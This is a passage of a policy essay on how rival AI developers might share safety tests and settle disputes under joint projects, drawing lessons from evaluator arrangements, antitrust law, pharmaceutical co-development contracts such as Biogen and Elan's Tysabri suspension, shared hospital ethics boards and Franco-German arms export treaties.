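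OpenAI and Anthropic never completed a proposed deal to test each other's AI. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a podcast's account that the talks had reached formal contracting and that "at some point the deal was abandoned for unknown reasons." Nobody has published a better-sourced explanation.

Ehsan suggests three possible reasons: a rival would learn where each model breaks, it could use the answers to train a cheaper copy, and its written warnings would make it legally riskier to keep selling the model. The first two fit the reported terms poorly. Paying customers could already question these models through the same kind of interface, and the ban on keeping data would have made copying harder. The legal explanation is more plausible, although the companies accepted a similar risk in 2025 when they published faults in each other's models.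 The lawyers may equally have failed to agree on some ordinary term, or the companies may have lost interest.

Even if they had signed it, the agreement would have been a poor model for a joint project, because partners need test results before release. The ban on keeping data would also have made disputes harder to settle, because a tester that has deleted its transcripts can't prove what the model did, and the developer can't check the grading. The partners could avoid this by leaving the transcripts with a neutral evaluator, which would keep them for a fixed time and open them only if the partners disagreed.

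The idea still has prominent supporters. Elon Musk proposed something similar in September, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", as Ehsan reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier ModelForum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a broader agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. For instance, a company that discovered a new way to make models ignore their safeguards could warn the others before attackers used it on their models.

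Felstead notes that the sharing is voluntary and very few details of how it works are public. Outsiders can't tell how often members share anything, or whether they pass on transcripts or only short warnings. The agreement also can't replace a contract between partners. A university or defence ministry that develops a model with a member isn't a party to the agreement, and a member that has signed can still decline to share a particular result.

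### Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

An outside evaluator can examine a company's secrets and share only the conclusions. This could help two partners that don't trust each other with their data, as long as the company being evaluated can't rewrite those conclusions.

In September 2026 Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that in private talks both companies had sought significant control over publication. It cited two unnamed people who knew about the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company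 from working at another at the same time.

An evaluator that knows both companies' methods is best placed to explain why their scores differ. That second measure would ban evaluators from working for both companies, so partners would lose this help unless they made an exception for their joint model.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators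 may say when it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some laboratories, under which review firms may publish confidential details without the company's consent.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. That argument is reasonable, but a person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as vital intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. For example, facts about training may explain why a model behaves dangerously.

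Another weakness is that an evaluator can depend on the developer for payment. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a joint project, the partners could split the bill so that neither could end the evaluator's contract alone.

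They could also agree that the evaluator gives its full report to a few named people at both companies, and that any cuts apply only to the public version. Otherwise the company that owns the secret could remove a passage its partner needs to apply its own threshold.

### The planned standards body

Partners would have less to negotiate if the industry agreed on how to test models and report incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body for this purpose, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an AI counterpart to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers.

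The companies had first hoped to work with the government. Drawing on The Information's reporting, 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

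SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners disagreed about whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted the Center had enough resources. The planners also hadn't decided who would have to take part. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of openly available models out of the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared SAFA would become a barrier to such competitors.

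As of late September, the companies were still choosing leaders for the planned group. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the group at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and that it would operate without government oversight.

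*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore have to choose auditors before SAFA can set auditors' qualifications. Three bills in Congress would go further and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with its own testing regime and the power to block dangerous models.

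A common standard would make two partners' scores easier to compare. The partners would still have to decide what to do about a score, and one could consider the remaining risk acceptable when the other didn't.

### Trade secrets, copying, liability and classified tests

Trade secrets are a serious obstacle to sharing safety tests between rivals, but partners in a joint project can often avoid it because they need to share less than they fear. To apply a threshold, a partner needs to know what the model did in testing and under which conditions, but seldom needs the training recipe. When it does, a neutral evaluator can read the recipe and report only the safety implications. Partners who train a model together already share many secrets, so the problem mainly concerns each company's other models.

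Distillation copies a model by training a second model on its answers. Ehsan points out that anyone who can question a model can collect the answers needed to do this. A contract can forbid training on the answers and limit the number of questions, but too low a limit would prevent the repeated attempts that good testing requires. An evaluator with no model of its own has much less reason to copy one. If both partners hold the weights, neither needs to distil the model.

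Musk argued that a company would face "enormous" legal consequences if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. The warning would be evidence that the company knew of the risk, so lawyers may advise a company not to ask for one. But staying ignorant is also risky, because a court may ask what a careful company would have found out. A company that investigates a warning and records a good reason for its decision is in a better position than one that ignores it. The partners could agree to answer every serious warning in writing within a fixed number of days, and not to release the model until they have answered. A company that released a dangerous model without a good answer would still be worse off for having been warned, which is a reason for the public to want more warnings.

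The first company to volunteer for outside tests is at a disadvantage because it creates a paper trail that its competitors don't have. A law requiring all of them to test would remove this disadvantage.

Government secrecy is harder to negotiate, since employees who disclose classified results may be committing a crime. Security-cleared staff at the developer can sometimes see the details and fix the model, but the other partner may have no cleared staff. Before the test begins, the partners should ask the agency for permission to share a minimum result, such as whether the model crossed a named threshold. If the agency refuses, the partner without clearance can't apply its own policy to the classified risk, and has to decide before the test whether to rely on the agency's judgement or stay out of that part of the project.

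### What competition law allows

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits agreements between rivals. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

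The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives research partners additional protection against antitrust claims. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a research joint venture, and its definition of research includes testing and the exchange of research information. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. The Act doesn't protect exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't reasonably require.

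The European Union also treats joint research favourably. Its treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Commission Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research and development agreements. To qualify, competitors must have a combined market share of no more than 25% and give all partners access to the final results, among other conditions. An agreement that fixes prices or limits output generally loses the exemption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together may well exceed 25% of a market for frontier models. Their cooperation wouldn't automatically be illegal, but if it restricted competition, they would have to justify it on its merits.

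Sharing test questions, results and incident reports is therefore fairly safe if the partners leave out prices and commercial plans. The danger grows when they agree on what to do about a bad result. Felstead examines four versions of a pause, taken from a 2023 proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

| Version | What the developers agree | Felstead's view of the risk under US law |
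|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because section 1 requires an agreement |
| Pausing agreement | To pause when any party's model fails a dangerous-capability test | Considerable; a court could condemn it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each hires the same auditor and pauses if its own or another developer's model fails | Still a risk, though objective tests and an independent auditor would help the defence |
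| Legal requirement | Nothing; a law orders the pause | None |

These versions concern rivals that pause their separate models. Two companies that pause a model they are building together are in a better position, because neither would have had that product without the other. Felstead cites Judge Frank Easterbrook's view that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation "contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". This reasoning should support a right to stop the joint model. A clause that also stopped each partner's own competing models would look much more like a limit on output.

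American antitrust law applies the rule of reason to organisations that develop standards, but only if their procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected. This protection covers the organisation, not the participating companies. If SAFA's founders excluded developers of open models from writing the standards, they would weaken both their legal position and their claim to speak for the industry.

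Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, according to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

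The consumers rely almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in which he urged restraint in developing the most advanced systems and said certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers argue in their complaint that the essay was an offer and Altman's response an acceptance, so the companies made their agreement "in public". They also cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

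This evidence seems thin. Lehane confirmed that the companies were cooperating on safety, which could mean writing test standards, but didn't say they had agreed on a slower pace. Rivals may also reach the same decision separately without breaking section 1. But the case gives company lawyers a new reason for caution, since future plaintiffs may use executives' open discussion of slowing down as evidence.

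The companies disagree about whether they need an exemption. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024. Lehane said OpenAI saw no need for an exemption and compared the work to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Both could be right, because they may have different activities in mind. Existing law probably allows joint testing, but a promise among rivals to delay their models is much riskier. Felstead adds that fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation even if the companies would win, which is an argument for official guidance.

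Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. By mid-September their bill had become part of an annual defence bill, though Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year. As described, the exemption covers sharing information, so it would give little protection to rivals that agreed to pause after reading each other's results.

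## How do drug companies and hospitals decide whose safety rules bind?

Drug companies often develop medicines together, and outsiders can read many of their contracts because companies listed on a US stock exchange must file important ones with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies may black out some passages. BioNTech and Genentech's *Collaboration Agreement* (2016), for example, omits details that the companies considered immaterial to investors and likely to cause competitive harm if disclosed.

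Biogen and Elan's *Antegren Development and Marketing Collaboration Agreement* (2000) is especially useful because the partnership later faced an emergency. Elan, an Irish company, was testing Antegren, a drug for multiple sclerosis and inflammatory bowel disease that was later sold as Tysabri. Biogen, an American company, joined Elan to finish developing the drug and sell it. The public copy omits each company's share of the costs, the royalty rates and the list of major markets, but it includes the full article on safety information. Microsoft and OpenAI, by contrast, announced terms on ownership and payment but very little about safety.

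### How two companies run one drug

Biogen and Elan each had three seats on a joint steering committee, which approved the overall strategy, the yearly plan and the budget. At least two of each company's members had to be vice-presidents or more senior. The committee met at least four times a year. A joint project team below it met monthly, designed the trials and prepared applications to drug regulators.

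Both bodies had to decide unanimously. The companies took turns appointing the committee's chair, who had no casting vote. A routine proposal passed without a vote if nobody objected and the members understood that they were approving something. The committee's decisions bound both companies but couldn't change the contract.

If the project team couldn't agree, the dispute went to the steering committee, then to a formal procedure that included special meetings of the two chief executives. The chief executives or their deputies also met twice a year to discuss the partnership's problems. Executives can settle disputes that specialists can't, partly because they can offer concessions on other issues. This is a drawback in safety disputes, because executives can end up bargaining over a doubt about a trial along with those other issues.

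Larger partnerships may divide the work among several committees, as Seton Hall Law explains in its teaching material on drug partnerships. BioNTech and Genentech had separate committees for research, development, manufacturing and sales. This puts specialists in charge of each subject, but the partners then have to decide who handles a problem that affects more than one committee. A contaminated batch, for instance, is a manufacturing fault, a danger to trial patients and a threat to sales.

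Work can also begin before the partners have agreed on all of this. Pfizer and BioNTech started on their Covid-19 vaccine in March 2020 under a letter of intent and an interim agreement (Pfizer, 2020). In April, BioNTech (2020) added that Pfizer would contribute its clinical research, regulatory, manufacturing and distribution operations, and that the companies wanted to test several candidates in people quickly. When partners move this fast, the interim agreement needs its own safety terms, because the first volunteers may get the product before the lawyers finish the main contract.

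### When the committee can't agree

Some contracts give one partner the final decision. In a drug collaboration described in an FTC file, a joint committee decides on applications to regulators. If its members can't agree, the company that records the product's sales as its own revenue decides. Each company therefore has the final say on only some products.

Biogen and Elan divided regulatory work by territory. Biogen was to apply for approval in North America, and Elan in the rest of the world except Japan, which they left to the steering committee. But neither could file an application until the project team had approved it. The result of a disagreement depended on its subject:

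| Subject | Whose agreement the contract required | If the companies disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Applying for approval of the drug | Both companies' team leaders | No application until they resolved the dispute |
| Changing the safety warnings on the label | Both companies' team leaders | No change until they resolved the dispute |
| Developing the drug for a further disease | Both, if they were to share the cost | The willing company could continue alone at its own expense |
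| Using technology that might infringe an outsider's patent | Both | If the dispute procedure failed, neither could proceed while either believed it would infringe |

Unanimity protects patients from risky new steps but can harm them by delaying warnings. If Biogen had wanted a stronger warning on the label and Elan had thought the evidence too weak, the old label would have stayed in place while they argued. The contract also required the project team to approve any "material documents or reports" before a company sent them to a regulator. If read literally, that could include an urgent report of a death.

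Another clause reduces this danger by committing both companies to "fulfill all their safety surveillance and pharmacovigilance regulatory obligations". (Pharmacovigilance means watching for and reporting a drug's harmful effects.) Even without this clause, a private contract can't extend a legal deadline, so a company that had to report a death couldn't excuse a late report by blaming its partner.

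Drug contracts that give one partner the final say commonly bar that partner from using it to make the other break the law or do something the other reasonably considers unsafe. This exception protects the objecting company's conscience and legal position, but not necessarily patients. A company that refuses to run a trial keeps its own staff out of it, but the partner may still be free to run the trial elsewhere. To prevent that, the objecting company needs a right to stop the trial.

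Biogen and Elan agreed to something close to a right to stop work, but over patents rather than safety. If they couldn't settle whether they needed an outsider's patent, neither could go ahead with the affected work where "at least one of the Parties believes" it would infringe. One company's belief was therefore enough to pause the work. The same wording would work for a safety threshold, though a partner could then halt the project just by asserting a belief. Requiring evidence would make that harder.

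Companies can also disagree about whether a trial is worth running. BioNTech and Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in June 2025 to develop a cancer drug together, and they generally share the costs equally. If one declines to pay for a new trial, the other may run it at its own expense, but BioNTech notes that the joint development committee still oversees it. Biogen and Elan's contract left such work in the "sole control" of the company that wanted it. The newer arrangement is safer for both companies because an injury in one partner's trial can affect the drug everywhere.

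### The agreement on safety data

Partners usually set out how they exchange safety data in a separate agreement, which their safety staff can update without reopening the main contract. Typically, one company keeps a global database of every reported side effect. The agreement names who collects reports, who judges whether the drug could be the cause, and who informs each regulator. It also sets a time limit for passing a report to the other partner, often a day or two when a patient has died.

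The single database matters most for rare harms. If two companies each see one case of a very rare disease among their own patients, each might dismiss it as chance, but two cases in the same database are much harder to dismiss.

Biogen and Elan's safety departments had to meet within 60 days of the contract taking effect to agree on the format, timing and content of their safety data exchanges. In each territory, the company that sponsored the trial or held the drug's licence had to monitor safety and report to the regulator, and the other company had to give it the data on all reported side effects. The companies jointly owned the trial data and each could keep a full copy, so neither had to rely on the other's summary. AI companies that test each other's models have rarely shared this much information.

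Legal deadlines determine how fast the partners must act. In US trials of new drugs, the sponsor (the company or person responsible for the trial) must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction to the FDA, the American drug regulator, if the drug is a suspected cause. The report is due within 7 calendar days of the sponsor first receiving the information. According to Advarra's *Q&A*, this limit comes from rules revised in September 2010. A 7-day limit for an initial report by telephone or fax already existed.

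Other serious and unexpected reactions have a 15-day limit, but official texts differ on when it starts. The FDA counts from the day the sponsor first receives the information. Under the regulation, in the 2019 edition reproduced by LegalFix, the limit runs from the day the sponsor determines that the case qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that investigated for two weeks before deciding could meet the regulation's deadline but miss the one the FDA describes.

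Neither version counts the sponsor's 7 days from when a partner hears about the case. On the wording alone, a partner could hold a report for three weeks and the sponsor would still have its full 7 days after receiving it. The regulator can't easily prevent this delay by shortening the sponsor's deadline, but the partners can by setting deadlines for each other.

Definitions matter as much as deadlines. eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the official online text of the US rule, defines an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Urgent reports to the FDA cover only reactions that the drug may have caused. If partners exchange all adverse events, as Biogen and Elan did, each can judge for itself which ones the drug may have caused. A partner that received only the cases the other had already attributed to the drug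 would miss any that the other had wrongly ruled out.

### Why the European licence holder stays responsible

European law puts the company that holds a medicine's licence, called the marketing authorisation holder, in charge of safety monitoring, however the partners divide the work. It may hire another company to collect reports or run the database, but under the European Medicines Agency's guidelines it keeps ultimate responsibility for every safety task and for the quality of the whole system. It must also name a qualified person in the EU who is responsible for safety monitoring.

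Pfizer, for example, ran the main trial of the vaccine it developed with BioNTech and distributed it in most of the world, but BioNTech's manufacturing subsidiary held the European licence. If Pfizer had been slow to pass on safety reports, European regulators could have held BioNTech responsible. A licence holder in this position needs a contractual right to inspect its partner's safety work because it will have to answer for that work.

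The EU's AI Act treats a model's provider similarly, but the medicines rules are more specific about what work a company may delegate and who must be in charge.

### How Biogen and Elan suspended Tysabri

The FDA approved Tysabri for multiple sclerosis on 23 November 2004. The drug earned nearly $10 million in its first month, and FDAnews reported that analysts expected sales of up to $3 billion a year. According to an FDA statement reprinted by Medindia, Biogen Idec (Biogen's name after a merger) gave the FDA preliminary information on 18 February 2005 about two patients in its trials. One had died of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain disease, and doctors suspected the other had it too.

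Ten days later, Biogen Idec and Elan (2005) stopped supplying Tysabri, told doctors to stop giving it, and suspended dosing in every trial. They acted on one confirmed and one suspected case. The FDA supported the decision but still believed the drug offered "great hope" to patients.

The companies could have argued for keeping Tysabri on the market with a warning against combining it with Avonex, an older multiple sclerosis drug that Biogen sold. Both patients had taken the two drugs together, so the combination might have been to blame. A third case soon made that explanation much less likely. BioWorld reported that a patient in a Crohn's disease trial had died of PML without taking any drug of Avonex's type. Doctors had recorded the cause of death as a brain tumour, and the companies' investigation led to the new diagnosis. A summary of the trial's side effects would have repeated the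 error, which is a strong argument for keeping the underlying records.

Biogen could still sell Avonex while Tysabri was off the market, but Elan had no comparable drug for multiple sclerosis and so had more reason to delay. Even so, the two companies announced the suspension together. Agreement was easier because nobody disputed that PML was a serious harm, the FDA already knew about the cases, and both companies faced lawsuits if more patients died.

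A suspension is easier to accept if the drug might return. The companies convened a panel of PML experts as a first step towards bringing Tysabri back, according to Pink Sheet's *Tysabri Withdrawn Pending Analysis Of Safety Signal In Long-Term Trial* (2005). They then offered examinations to former trial patients. Pharmaceutical Business Review reports that more than 1,500 people from the Crohn's and rheumatoid arthritis trials were eligible and 88% took part. The total remained at three confirmed PML cases, two of them fatal.

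Biogen developed a restricted distribution plan for Tysabri, called TOUCH, which let only registered doctors, pharmacies and treatment centres handle the drug and required patients to enrol. The FDA allowed Tysabri back on the market on those terms in June 2006. If the filing terms of 2000 still applied, Biogen and Elan both had to approve the application to bring it back, so neither could have rushed the drug's return alone. The partnership lasted until Biogen Idec and Elan's *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2013) transferred Elan's interest to Biogen.

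### Why the ENHANCE results took so long

Merck and Schering-Plough had much less success handling a disappointing trial. The two American companies had formed a joint venture in 2000 to develop and sell cholesterol drugs. Its main products were Zetia (ezetimibe) and Vytorin, which combined ezetimibe with an older drug, simvastatin. The two drugs brought in about $5 billion in 2007.

The ENHANCE trial tested whether the combination slowed artery disease better than simvastatin alone. It enrolled 720 people with an inherited form of high cholesterol, treated them for two years, and used ultrasound to measure the thickness of the artery walls in their necks. The last patient finished in April 2006. The companies released the main results on 14 January 2008, 21 months later.

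The combination had lowered cholesterol more than simvastatin alone, but it hadn't slowed the thickening. The artery walls thickened by an average of 0.0111 millimetres with the combination and 0.0058 millimetres with simvastatin alone, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The companies blamed the delay on problems with the ultrasound images. In November 2007, before releasing any results, they had announced that they would change the trial's main measurement to a single section of the artery. They dropped that plan after criticism, and a congressional committee began investigating in December.

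The companies said they hadn't known the results because the data were still "blinded", so the analysts couldn't see which patients had taken which drug. The image problems may well have been real, but changing the main measurement so late would have damaged confidence in the trial even if nobody had seen the results. The companies were also earning billions from the two drugs while they deliberated. In 2013 Merck, which had by then merged with Schering-Plough, agreed to pay $688 million to settle investors' lawsuits over the delay, without admitting wrongdoing.

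A joint committee gives little protection when both partners gain from the same delay. Neither Merck nor Schering-Plough had a commercial reason to insist on publication, and no one had reported an injury that would have triggered a 7-day or 15-day reporting deadline. Pressure to publish came from doctors, journalists and Congress. In September 2007 Congress had passed a law that requires the sponsors of many drug trials to post their results publicly, whether disappointing or dangerous, generally within a year of completing the main measurements.

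Doctors and patients spent almost two years without ENHANCE's results, which might have changed their choice of treatment. The results didn't prove that ezetimibe was useless, and in 2014 a later trial of 18,144 people, IMPROVE-IT, found that adding it to simvastatin modestly reduced heart attacks and strokes.

AI evaluations are usually more like ENHANCE than Tysabri. A test can show weak safeguards without anyone being injured, so the rules for reporting injuries may not apply. If both partners want to launch the model, they may have reasons to repeat the test or question the method. This would be harder if, before the test began, a contract had fixed the main measurement and the date for sharing the results.

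### Whose ethics board binds when hospitals share a trial?

Hospitals that run a study together face a problem closer to that of two organisations with conflicting AI safety policies. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most research on people before it starts. The board checks that the risks are reasonable and that volunteers understand what they are agreeing to. For decades, each hospital in a shared study usually had its own board review the same plan. One board might demand a change that another rejected, and a study at 50 hospitals could need 50 approvals.

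The US government now requires a single review board for most of the cooperative research it supports. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder of medical research, applied the requirement to its studies from January 2018, and a broader federal rule followed in January 2020. The broader rule covers the American part of a study and has exceptions, such as when a law requires more than one board. The agency that supports the research chooses the board or accepts one that the lead institution proposes.

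This is a lead-party rule, since one institution's reviewers decide for all of them, but the agency can refuse the lead institution's choice of board. That check is valuable because some boards are more lenient than others, and researchers who could always choose their own would have a reason to look for a lenient one. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel. Two rejected it and one approved it.

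The hospitals sign a reliance agreement, in which one agrees to rely on the other's board. It sets out who reports injuries, who tells the volunteers about new risks and who investigates a breach. Negotiating a new agreement for each study would lose much of the time saved by sharing a board, so more than a thousand institutions have joined a standard one called SMART IRB.

Each hospital still checks its own researchers' training and conflicts of interest, applies state law, and may require separate reviews, such as one for radiation safety. Its officials can also refuse to host a study that the single board has approved, which doesn't stop the study at other hospitals. They can't host a study that the board has rejected.

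This arrangement avoids the deadlock that requiring unanimity can cause, but it protects only the patients of the hospital that objects. That is enough for many medical studies, because the risk falls mainly on the volunteers. It would be less suitable for an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because a partner that refused to take part would face the same danger as everyone else.

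The evidence that a single board saves time is moderately good. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner et al., 2010) compared hospitals that used a central board for cancer trials with hospitals that didn't. Reviews at hospitals using the central board finished about a month sooner and took less staff time. But at its size then, the board cost more to run than it saved. The hospitals using it had also chosen to join, and may have been better organised to begin with. A hospital new to the system has to set up reliance agreements and learn another board's procedures, which can use up the early savings.

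Much less is known about whether single review is weaker. Researchers can count the days to approval, but they have no accepted measure of whether a board made the right decision. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the federal agencies examine ways to measure how well boards protect volunteers. Local boards repeated one another's work, but this gave them several chances to catch a mistake. Without a measure of protection, researchers can't tell whether a faster approval came from removing duplicate work or from removing a reviewer who would have noticed a problem.

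### How far the comparison with AI holds

A regulator can refuse to license a drug that two companies develop together. Biogen and Elan knew that the FDA would also judge their trials, so if they disagreed about whether a trial had shown enough, neither gained much by persuading the other to accept weak evidence. AI models don't need a US agency's approval before release, and the European Commission doesn't license each model in advance either. Two AI partners may therefore be making the final decision themselves, which makes a bad compromise more dangerous.

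AI law has begun to include reporting deadlines like those in medicine. California's SB 53 generally gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the limits range from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Partners in a joint AI project could build a safety data agreement around these limits, as drug companies do with theirs.

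AI partners would find it harder than drug companies and hospitals to agree on what to report. A doctor can usually establish that a patient died, even if the cause is uncertain. AI partners may disagree about whether anything harmful happened at all, for instance when a model gives a user part of a dangerous recipe that is already in textbooks. Drug companies can also estimate how much harm a drug adds by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Nobody can run a trial like that for a catastrophe that hasn't occurred, so two AI partners with the same test results may still estimate the risk very differently.

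Recall works better for some AI models than for drugs. When Biogen and Elan suspended Tysabri, they had to reach doctors and clinics, and they couldn't remove the doses patients had already received. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours, but it can't recall weights it has published. Partners can therefore suspend first and investigate afterwards, as Biogen and Elan did, only if they have kept control of the weights.

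## How do states that build weapons together handle different rules?

Governments that build weapons together often disagree about who should have them, unlike Biogen and Elan, which agreed on who should get their drug if it was safe. The finished weapon contains parts from several countries, and each government licenses its own companies' exports. A government that objects to a customer can stop a partner's sale by refusing to license the export of one part.

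France and Germany have argued for decades about export rules for the weapons they build together. In Defense News' *France, Germany aim to unify their clashing weapons export rules* (2019), Wolfgang Rudischhauser of Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy traces the dispute to different "strategic cultures". Germany considers itself a "peace power", while France plans for an "intervention army". The disagreement is hard to avoid because exports spread the cost of developing a weapon over more buyers. A working paper from the same academy (BAKS, 2019) argues that Europeans can have only two of three things: a competitive arms industry, limited defence budgets, and export controls that one country can impose on a joint product.

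### From a promise not to block to a 20% threshold

The French and German defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, settled the first agreement in December 1971 and February 1972, according to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019). Under it, neither government would normally stop the other from exporting weapons they had developed or produced together. Either could refuse a licence for its components only in exceptional cases, after consulting the other.

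In 1978 Israel protested to West Germany about a French plan to sell Syria anti-tank missiles that France and West Germany had developed together. According to Leber (2019), in *Der deutsch-israelische Raketenstreit von 1978*, the West German government said it was powerless because France could decide freely. Israel rejected this, with some justification in Leber's view, but France completed the sale. The agreement with France had let West Germany disclaim responsibility for a weapon its own industry helped to make.

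French weapons that merely contained German parts had less protection. GRIP (2021), an analysis from a Belgian peace research institute, records that in 2012 and 2014 Germany blocked exports of two French armoured vehicles, the VAB and the Aravis, to Saudi Arabia and one other country by stopping German subcontractors from supplying components.

Plans for a joint fighter aircraft made these disputes more expensive. *Reworking the Franco-German Arms Export Policies* (Tran, 2019) reports that Eric Trappier, who chaired the French aerospace industry's association, called in April 2019 for a revision of the 1972 agreement. The governments were already working on one. In the draft that the German newspaper taz published, each government recognised that the other would go on applying its own national law, and they didn't attempt to write a common export policy. That October they agreed on a legally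 binding text at a meeting in Toulouse, according to Finabel's *Towards a common EU arms export policy*.

Under the 2019 agreement, if German parts make up less than 20% of a French weapon's value, Germany should normally license them without delay, and France should do the same for Germany. Spain joined through a treaty signed in Paris in September 2021. The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2025), explains how to calculate the share.

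Suppose a French company sells a radar system to a country outside the treaty for €50 million. The result depends on how much of it comes from Germany:

| German parts in the €50 million system | Share | What Germany must do |
|---|---|---|
| €8 million | 16% | License the parts without delay, unless the sale compromises its direct interests or national security |
| €10 million | 20% | Unclear: the main text requires a share "below" the threshold, the annex one that "does not exceed" it |
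| €8 million, plus €3 million inside a Spanish company's €5 million subsystem | 22% | Apply its ordinary export rules |
| €12 million | 24% | Apply its ordinary export rules |

If Germany's share is 16%, France alone judges whether the sale meets the countries' shared international commitments. If it is 24%, Germany can refuse the sale over the buyer's human rights record, unless the governments have recognised the companies' work as a long-term industrial project, which separate rules protect.

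The treaty leaves training and spare parts out of the total, so the French company can't reduce the German share by selling more of them. If the buyer pays €20 million for these in a €70 million contract, the €12 million German share is still measured against the remaining €50 million, which makes it 24% rather than 17%. The company also has to count German parts that arrive through any direct supplier providing more than 2% of the system's value. In the example, that includes the Spanish company, which provides 10%. The UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* describes a standard certificate on which the companies declare these values.

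A part's share of a weapon's value is a poor measure of its importance. The treaty partly corrects for this by excluding a list of goods from the threshold, including missiles, guns, tank turrets and the engines of crewed military aircraft. Germany could therefore still block the export of a crewed French military aircraft over a German engine worth 10% of the aircraft's price.

The threshold also doesn't apply to weapons that the governments develop together. Any partner may object to a sale of these weapons, however small its contribution, but only if the sale compromises its direct interests or national security. The exporting country must tell its partners about a possible sale well before formal negotiations begin. A partner that intends to object must say so within two months, and the governments then hold high-level talks in which the objector must look for alternatives. The treaty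 doesn't settle whether the sale may go ahead if the talks fail. It also doesn't define "direct interests", and Augen geradeaus!'s *Deutsch-französische Rüstungvorhaben* (2019) observed that this left plenty of room for argument about where those interests begin.

### Germany's block on the Eurofighter

Germany's longest dispute over a jointly built weapon, the Eurofighter, was mainly with Britain. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain each make parts for every aircraft, whichever country sells it, and German factories build the centre fuselage. The four governments reportedly promised in the 1980s not to obstruct one another's exports.

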